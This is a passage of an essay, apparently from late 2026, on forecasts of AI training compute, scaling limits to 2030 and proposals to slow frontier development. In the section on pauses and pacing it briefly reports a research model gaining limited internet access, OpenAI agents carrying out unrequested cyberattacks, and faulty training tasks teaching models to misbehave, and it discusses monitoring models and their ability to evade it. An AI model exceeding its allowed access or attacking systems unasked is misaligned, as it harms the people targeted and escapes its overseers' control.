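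Lohn and Musser did not expect this. They noticed that GPT-3 had fallen below the trend line and correctly concluded that growth was probably already slowing. They also expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on "massive increases in compute usage". They were only half right, because methods did become more efficient, but Grok 4 also took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3.

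They were cautious partly because it was difficult to make many chips work together. Nvidia and Microsoft had used 4,480 GPUs for Megatron-Turing, a language model with 530 billion parameters, and some experts doubted that developers could go much further. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 246 million GPU-hours, equivalent to running 28,000 GPUs for a year. Growth of 4–5× a year was much slower than OpenAI's 2018 rate, but fast enough to pass limits that looked close in 2022.

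### The price of the next improvement

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, asked what further gains would cost. They collected 1,058 papers and compared the error rates of deep learning systems with the hardware used to train them. For ImageNet, the hardware had grown as roughly the 14th power of the improvement. Cutting the top-1 error from 11.5% to 5%, a factor of 2.3, would therefore multiply the compute by

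2.3¹⁴ ≈ 116,000

At their assumed prices, the training run would cost about $100 billion. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable and that the field therefore needed far more efficient methods or a different kind of machine learning.

The exact price was never reliable, because an exponential formula fitted the data about as well and gave $10¹⁹, many times the output of the world economy. Computing also became cheaper. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the same amount of computation would cost on the order of $10 billion rather than $100 billion.

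Thompson and colleagues had said their warning would hold unless methods became more efficient, and methods did become more efficient. But they also measured progress on separate tests, such as labelling images or recognising names in text, and did not anticipate general models with thousands of uses. These models made much larger training runs worth paying for, because a company might pay $10 billion for one, though nobody would pay that much for somewhat better image labels.

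### What Ajeya Cotra got right and wrong

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. She used "biological anchors", such as the amount of computation in a human brain, to guess how much compute the training would take. She then forecast spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares these assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. The tournament's superforecasters, generalists with good forecasting records on other subjects, expected $35 million by the end of 2024, but developers had already spent more than that on a single run by 2023. Grok 4's estimated training cost in 2025 was about half Cotra's figure and 14 times the superforecasters'.

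Many forecasters in the tournament multiplied the cost of recent training runs by a modest factor, arguing that costs had been stable at around $10 million and that major companies were cutting back. Cotra instead considered what companies could pay if AI proved valuable. The relevant companies held $50–100 billion in cash and could borrow much more, so Cotra assumed that spending would double every two years from 2025 to 2040, then slow as it approached 1% of the largest country's GDP. After technology shares fell in 2022, Cotra thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 somewhat less likely.

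Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's report with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, but assumed algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, when it actually tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the forecast 3.6×. Over five years, that is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one.

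Cotra's main evidence was the 16-month doubling time from the experiment with AlexNet. Cotra then assumed a slower rate, expecting less progress on broad tasks than on a narrow one with a clear score. Astral Codex Ten argues that the opposite happened, because matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, while work on frontier models had much more. Cotra had warned that this part of the forecast had received the least attention. A later version of the model that uses Epoch AI's figures gives a median date for human-level AI of 2030 instead of 2043.

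### From compute to ability

OpenAI presented the growth in computing power it reported in 2018 as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, replied that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. For example, if progress depended on growth that no one could afford for long, progress would slow when that growth did. Growth in the largest training runs did slow after 2018, but language models kept improving quickly because they still had room to catch up with other kinds of model.

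Carey tried to relate compute to ability by using the brain as a benchmark. The median of the estimates Carey used was 10¹⁸ FLOP per second to simulate a brain, so simulating one for 18 years would take about 7 million petaflop/s-days. At OpenAI's rate of compute growth, an experiment would use that much within about 3.5 years. Grok 4 came close in 2025, seven years after Carey's forecast, with 5.8 million petaflop/s-days.

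This did not make Grok 4 the equal of an 18-year-old, because Carey's comparison assumed an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, and no one had one. Estimates of the brain's computing power also ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so the milestone could have been long past, out of reach, or anywhere in between.

### The scaling hypothesis

Soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3, the independent writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known forecast that scaling would keep producing better results. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes the strong scaling hypothesis as the view that developers need only find an architecture that scales and train ever larger networks, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally".

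Gwern argued that the last small reductions in a language model's loss would require logic, common sense and an understanding of other minds, because nothing else could predict the words the model still got wrong. A model first learns which letters are common, then words, then which words occur together. These steps reduce the loss a lot, but what remains is harder to learn and brings smaller reductions. For example, in the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit to the loss. Over about 70 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, but removing the error requires knowing something about names and people.

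Gwern also gave reasons for doubt. The world might not contain enough text to teach reasoning this way, or models might use all their capacity on facts and style. But GPT-3 had made the idea more plausible because its loss still followed the scaling law. Using that law, Gwern calculated that 1,000 times as much compute would lower the loss from 1.73 to about 1.24. Gwern did not know what a model with that loss could do, and knew of no one who did.

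Gwern expected developers to scale up by another 100 to 1,000 times. GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, and within about five years Grok 4 had taken more than 1,000 times as much. Gwern also asked whether GPT-3 would lead to models trained on text, images and video, with reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks such as coding. An editor's note added in October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." In a May 2022 follow-up, *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern wrote that "the curves have not bent".

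Gwern wrongly thought that Google Brain and DeepMind lacked the conviction to follow OpenAI and that an "arms race" was unlikely. The strong hypothesis also needs qualification, because OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and late 2025 came mainly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. These methods still used more compute, but the resulting models were not simply larger versions of GPT-3.

### The MATH and MMLU contests

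In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began a better-controlled test of forecasters. He paid people on the platform Hypermind to predict what the best AI scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition problems that require a worked-out answer, and MMLU, the collection of multiple-choice exams described earlier. The other two covered recognising actions in videos and labelling images altered to fool the network.

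| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score had been 6.9% in 2021, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had found even that pace surprisingly fast. Another group of forecasters, chosen for its good record and paid about $2,500, gave about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even in 2026.

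The MATH paper had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and that better algorithms would be necessary. This was correct, but those algorithms came within about a year. The 50.3% result came from Minerva, a large Google language model trained further on mathematical text, which wrote out its reasoning step by step. Earlier results had used neither technique to the same extent, so a trend based on them was a poor guide. Hypermind's contest software also contributed to the error by limiting how wide a range forecasters could give.

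Forecasts improved the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting*, reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly below the middle of the range Steinhardt had published a year earlier. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, somewhat above the middle of Steinhardt's range. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt. Hypermind's MMLU forecast missed badly again, with a July 2022 median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give about 74%.

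Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse than its AI experts. They initially gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, whose result appeared around the time they were answering. Knowing the field mattered more here than general forecasting skill, at least for experts who wrote down numbers and had a reason to be careful.

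People who believed in scale and people who asked for new methods could both cite the contest's results. According to Steinhardt, the 2023 gain on MMLU came mainly from larger models trained on more data. On MATH, about eight points of the gain probably came from training GPT-4 on step-by-step solutions.

Scores on altered images were the exception, rising more slowly than forecasters expected. This fits the complaint that deep networks improve faster in capability than in reliability.

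### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus in March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever". He also argued that they measure how well a model predicts words, not whether it understands them. When Marcus and a colleague gave GPT-3 a story about a very thirsty person who pours a little grape juice into cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drinks the mixture and dies.

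Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which uses explicit rules that apply to any value of a variable, as in algebra. A rule for addition works on numbers that no one has added before, while a network may fail on examples unlike its training data. Marcus's evidence included a 2021 contest in the video game NetHack, whose dungeon changes with every game. A program built on symbols beat the best deep learning entries by three to one.

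Marcus's essay correctly criticised some forecasts by enthusiasts. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, deep learning had replaced no radiologists. The systems mostly read images and made little use of the patient's written history, so Hinton was wrong to treat skill at one part of the job as skill at all of it.

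But Marcus also suggested that scaling might already be reaching diminishing returns, citing reasoning and common sense among the signs. Less than four months later, Minerva scored seven times the previous best on the MATH benchmark, and reasoning models later scored much higher. Another forecast, *larger language models may disappoint you*, was also too pessimistic. It predicted that future models would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and that "little will come of it". By 2026, OpenAI was reporting groundbreaking results in mathematics.

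Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was "about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That claim is still unsettled, but it is easier to defend than the suggestion that returns were already diminishing. A forecast of a wall is also hard to judge without a date. Marcus had already written in *Deep Learning* (2018) that the field "may well be approaching a wall", and said the idea went back to 2012.

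Reasoning models partly support Marcus's view. Developers train them on problems that an ordinary program can check, and coding agents run conventional software as they work, so both rely on symbolic tools. But a neural network still does the reasoning, and it improved through reinforcement learning and more computation rather than hand-written rules.

### Yann LeCun and the remaining sceptics

Yann LeCun's objection is different because he helped create deep learning and still relies on it. He once compared learning without labels to a cake, labelled training to the icing, and reinforcement learning to the cherry on top. Large language models confirmed the value of learning without labels. By 2026, though, some developers spent more compute on reinforcement learning than on learning without labels, as Cursor did with its coding model.

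Before leaving Meta in 2025, LeCun argued that developers would not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes what LeCun and others think is missing. One is the ability to learn from little experience. A teenager in Florida needs 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as far, plus billions of simulated ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the teenager has already spent years learning how objects and people move. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about driving but still cannot drive, and their parameters usually stay fixed after training, so they do not keep learning from their work.

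The other gap is a world model, an internal model of how actions lead to consequences. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, is working on world models that can plan. Its approach builds on JEPA, a design that predicts a compressed description of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. For a video, for example, the description can leave out the exact movement of leaves but include the movement of a car. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before on command. So far, planning with such models works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

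Ilya Sutskever, whose early success came from betting on scale, now says that the field is in an "age of research again, just with big computers". Other start-ups are pursuing reinforcement learning with less human-written material. World models can still involve scaling, since Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that it would build "massive" ones. The publication Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and notes that language models might reach AGI before any of the alternatives.

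To test the sceptics' claims, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts as "just scaling". Otherwise, LeCun could attribute any success by a language model to a new training method, and his opponents could credit any success by a world model to scaling because it used a lot of compute.

The claim about experience is easier to test. It would be wrong if a system built mainly from a scaled-up language model could learn an unfamiliar job or physical skill with about as much practice as a person needs, and retain it. The claim about world models would be much weaker if language models could reliably carry out projects lasting weeks, since advocates of world models attribute failures on long tasks to a poor grasp of cause and effect. METR's time horizons have risen quickly, but they measure the length of well-defined tasks that models complete half the time, so they do not show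 whether models can carry out such projects reliably. The sceptics' case would also be weaker if AMI Labs' systems needed as much data and compute as language models to plan equally well.

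## Can compute keep growing until 2030?

Supplies of chips, power and data will probably allow a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. Compute is less certain to keep growing 5× a year until then, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only about 2.5× a year. Developers have made up the difference by using a larger share of the world's chips and training for longer, but both have limits.

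### Epoch AI's 2024 study

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* started from 4× annual growth in training compute and examined whether power, chip production, data, or delays inside large training systems might stop it. For each one, the researchers conservatively estimated the supply in 2030 and calculated the largest training run it would allow. They assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one company could get 10–40% of the available power or chips. They did not predict whether anyone would pay for such a run.

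Epoch AI counts chips in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same peak speed.

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
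| Delays | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Considering all the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

That would be 400 times Grok 4's estimated total. To reach it by mid-2030, compute would have to grow only 3.3× a year from Grok 4's level in July 2025. At 5× a year, it would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the top of the range for power. The study therefore supports several more years of fast growth, but its central estimate is well below where the current trend would lead.

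### Power

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each GPU needed up to 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

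The nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, had a combined power capacity of about 5 gigawatts. In a later paper with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs in 2030 would use 4–16 gigawatts.

Companies have added power quickly since the study. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. That could be enough power in total for the 2030 run, but it would be spread across many sites and mostly used for other things. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that AI companies divide their power about equally between training, experiments and inference.

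The largest known single site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceX's AI division. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, it could do about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is ten times the compute used to train Grok 4 but only a fortieth of the 2030 figure. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, so a site started in 2028 could still be ready for a 2030 training run.

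The electricity grid is slower to expand. In the United States, a new transmission line takes about ten years, and new power plants recently waited five years on average for a grid connection. Developers can avoid some of this delay by building gas or solar plants for their own use, which takes under two years. The 2024 study estimated that supplying the power would cost about 40% as much as the GPUs by 2030, so a company that can afford the GPUs can probably afford the power.

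### Chips and memory

In 2024, the bottlenecks in chip production were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that AI chips use. Manufacturing the processors themselves was not a bottleneck.

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100 equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to make about 100 million. They had sold roughly 20 million by the end of 2025. If cumulative sales grow 2.5× a year, they will pass 100 million in late 2027, well before the chips are needed.

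Production of Google's own chips, called TPUs, has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before. In 2024, Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship 1.5–2 million H100s that year.

Memory production may be harder to expand. Manufacturers increased their output of high-bandwidth memory partly by cutting production of the ordinary memory that phones and computers need. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, and that the average smartphone will cost about 29% more in 2026. AI companies can outbid phone makers, but once they have half the supply, outbidding others can double their share only once more. After that, they would need new factories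 or chips that do more with the same memory.

### The supply of text

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, though the figure could be as low as 100 trillion or, with private data, as high as 3,000 trillion. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion. At Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens would suit a model with 25 trillion parameters:

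6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI expected the text on the web to grow 50% by 2030, to 750 trillion tokens, but much of it is poor quality. Developers could train on the better text several times, or use images and video, which Epoch AI estimated would add about 400 trillion tokens. They can also have models write training data. Epoch AI guessed that this might double the cost of a run, because generating the data would take about as much compute as training on it.

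Synthetic data works best where a program can check it, as in mathematics and coding. Reinforcement learning (RL) on such problems also needs little new human text, so a shortage of text limits pretraining more than it limits total training compute.

### Delays inside a training run

More chips can process more text at once, but the layers must still run one after another, and so must the batches. Epoch AI estimated that even with unlimited chips, the forward and backward passes together take at least about 120 millionths of a second per layer.

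Training a model with 700 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of 60 million tokens, would take about 230 million batches. For the run to finish in nine months, each batch must take no more than a tenth of a second, which is enough time for about 850 layers. Epoch AI considered this roughly the largest possible model under these assumptions, and training it would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delays between groups of chips lower the limit, but even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is 15 times the size of the projected 2030 run, so these delays are unlikely to limit training runs this decade.

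### Five times against two and a half

If the computing power used by the largest run grows 5× a year and the computing power of new chips grows 2.5×, the largest run's share of that computing power doubles every year. A share that started at 1% would reach 64% after six years. In under seven years, the largest run would need more computing power than all the new chips could provide.

The real starting share is smaller. About 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, enough for 140 billion H100-hours a year. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million H100-hours, or 0.18% of that. This share could double every year for about nine years before reaching 100%.

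But no single training run will use anywhere near 100% of a year's supply of AI compute. OpenAI had an estimated 10–15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company with 12% used half of its chips on one run for six months, the run would take 3% of a year's supply. If the share used by one run doubles every year from Grok 4's level, it will reach that 3% limit in about four years, around 2029. The limit would be higher, and reached later, if the company's share of the world's chips grew.

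Longer training runs have filled part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year and would last a year by about March 2029, with a 90% range of February 2028 to November 2030. Much longer runs make little sense while chips and methods are improving. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a rival that starts a year later can do the same work with a third of the compute. In the most aggressive scenario in Epoch AI's earlier work, runs should not exceed six months.

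With run length included, the current growth rate divides up as follows:

5 = 2.5 (chips sold) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.4 (larger share of chips)

When runs stop getting longer, growth falls to about 3.6× a year. When the share stops rising as well, it falls to 2.5×.

The leading laboratories can still take a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta together used less than half of it at the end of 2025. The rest went to things like recommendation systems, smaller developers and other companies' cloud services. OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year, while the world's total tripled each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and their share grew by a third each year, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow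 only slightly faster than the world's total.

A fast-growing laboratory can also wait until a large training run would take up a smaller share of its chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in early 2025 would have tied up about half of OpenAI's 500,000 or so GPUs for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible". By the end of that year, the same number of chips would have been about 15% of OpenAI's total. Josh You considered tenfold annual growth in capacity unrealistic and fivefold growth ambitious but perhaps feasible.

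### Money

If the cost of the largest training run kept growing 3.5× a year, the recent rate given by Epoch AI, it would rise from $490 million for Grok 4 to about $260 billion by mid-2030. At the slower rate of 2.4× a year that Cottier and colleagues found, it would reach about $40 billion.

Buying the chips and data centres costs far more than any single training run. Epoch AI expected the industry's capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. This spending already takes up most of the largest cloud companies' operating profits.

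Even growth of 2.5× a year in new computing power depends on fast-rising budgets. The largest cloud companies have increased capital spending by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys about 49% more chip performance than the year before. Multiplied together, these give the current rate:

1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

If spending is $1 trillion in 2027, growth of 70% a year would take it to nearly $5 trillion in 2030. Once the leading labs can no longer increase their share, spending would have to more than double every year to keep compute growing 4× a year, and would pass $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. If spending stopped rising, the computing power sold each year would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.5× a year.

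Some future spending is hard to cancel. Inc. Russia, citing a draft prospectus seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over about ten years and must pay around 80% of it even if it doesn't use the capacity. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, argues that demand would hold up even if models improved 20–30% more slowly, because customers can already use them for far more work than the available chips can handle. Menlo's stake in Anthropic is worth about $14 billion, so Murphy has a strong interest in this being true. If he is right, companies could keep buying chips for inference while the largest training runs grew more slowly.

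### Pauses and delays

Developers can also choose to slow down. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It then resumed training with stricter controls.

Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on security and alignment. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the chief executive said no security incident caused the delay. Anthropic is also testing a rule that staff must wait 14 days after training a new model before using it for research on making the next one more capable.

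At 5× a year, the largest run grows by about 20% in six weeks, so a single delay of this length barely affects the long-run trend. The delay is also hard to verify. According to the blog Tech Trenches, outsiders did not see the original start date and will not see the new one, and Anthropic's share prospectus had already listed the delay as a business risk in October. Tech Trenches still says Anthropic probably did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

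### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei's main reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Amodei argued that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

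The second essay outlines a law for frontier developers. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its next one, except for safety work. An agency could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on compute but gives no values for them. One weakness of compute caps is that a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per model would have allowed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

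Some people who want more caution doubt that the rules would accomplish much. Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and audits but expects that a company could meet the wording of such a law without making its models safer. Tech Trenches objects that a large, newly listed company can easily afford testing and waiting periods, while a smaller one trying to catch up has the same overhead costs and much less money.

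The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6–7 months behind, but would be 13–14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the lead would shrink more slowly than people expect. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's first essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back.

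### Limits on loss or on research compute

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. They would not train past a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough, for example by finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's test data. OpenAI's best model was at 0.732 in November 2026, and reaching 0.70 would take two or three months at that year's rate of improvement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

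A limit on loss would account for better algorithms, unlike a limit on compute. But it would ignore gains from RL, as Kaplan showed with the scores of o3 and GPT-4.5. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes Kaplan's other objections. A developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more RL, where faulty training tasks can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic has evidence that such tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

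In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a limit on loss but think other measures would work better. In their extreme example of cheating, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be very capable. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that later broke the limit could apply all these methods at once and catch up quickly. Even so, they think the time gained would probably be worth it.

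*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable. Companies would report how they use their chips, and auditors would check the reports. In the paper's example, a company starts at 64% and moves most of the difference to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, and they think a year would probably not be enough. Companies could still buy more chips under the cap, so total compute could grow as before even if training runs did not.

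### How likely is a slowdown?

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard says that the trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030". Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and listed a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. But in a May 2026 article on the laboratories' share of compute, Epoch AI called the growth of compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". The two views are compatible if the leading laboratories can keep increasing their share for a few more years, but growth could slow before 2030 if they reach the limit sooner.

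The essay *Slowdown After 2028* makes the strongest case for an earlier and longer slowdown. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, so repeating the increase of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20–25 years. If compute now grows 5× a year, it would then grow about 1.5–1.7× a year, close to the rate before 2010 and to what better chips alone would provide. The essay also predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time, and suggests that training on reasoning may mostly bring out abilities that pretraining has already created. OpenAI's mathematical results in 2026 do not show whether this is right, because its base models improved as well.

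The essay's argument depends heavily on spending. Chip production and power have grown quickly enough to support larger training runs, but the slowdown described in the essay would follow if spending levelled off. OpenAI's flat revenue in late 2026 makes that easier to imagine, though Anthropic's growth makes it less likely.

### What slower compute growth would do

Progress would slow but not stop if compute growth fell by half. If compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15×. With compute growing 2.5× a year instead, effective compute would still grow 7.5×, which is 74% of the current pace on a logarithmic scale. The table also shows the result with MIRI's much higher estimate of efficiency growth, 60× a year.

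| Growth in training compute per year | Pace if efficiency grows 3× | Pace if efficiency grows 60× |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5× | 74% | 88% |
| 1.5× | 56% | 79% |
| None | 41% | 72% |

If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose in step with effective compute, a slowdown to 74% of the previous pace would mean gains of about 10 points a year instead of 14. This is only a rough estimate because much of the recent gain came from new uses of compute, such as longer reasoning, rather than from larger training runs.

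The table probably understates the slowdown, because it assumes that algorithms would improve as fast as before, but researchers need compute for experiments, and some methods help only in larger runs. AI could offset some of this by speeding up research, as METR believes it already does at Anthropic. Epoch AI does not expect a sudden stop, because the world's stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat, and companies could use those chips to train new models.
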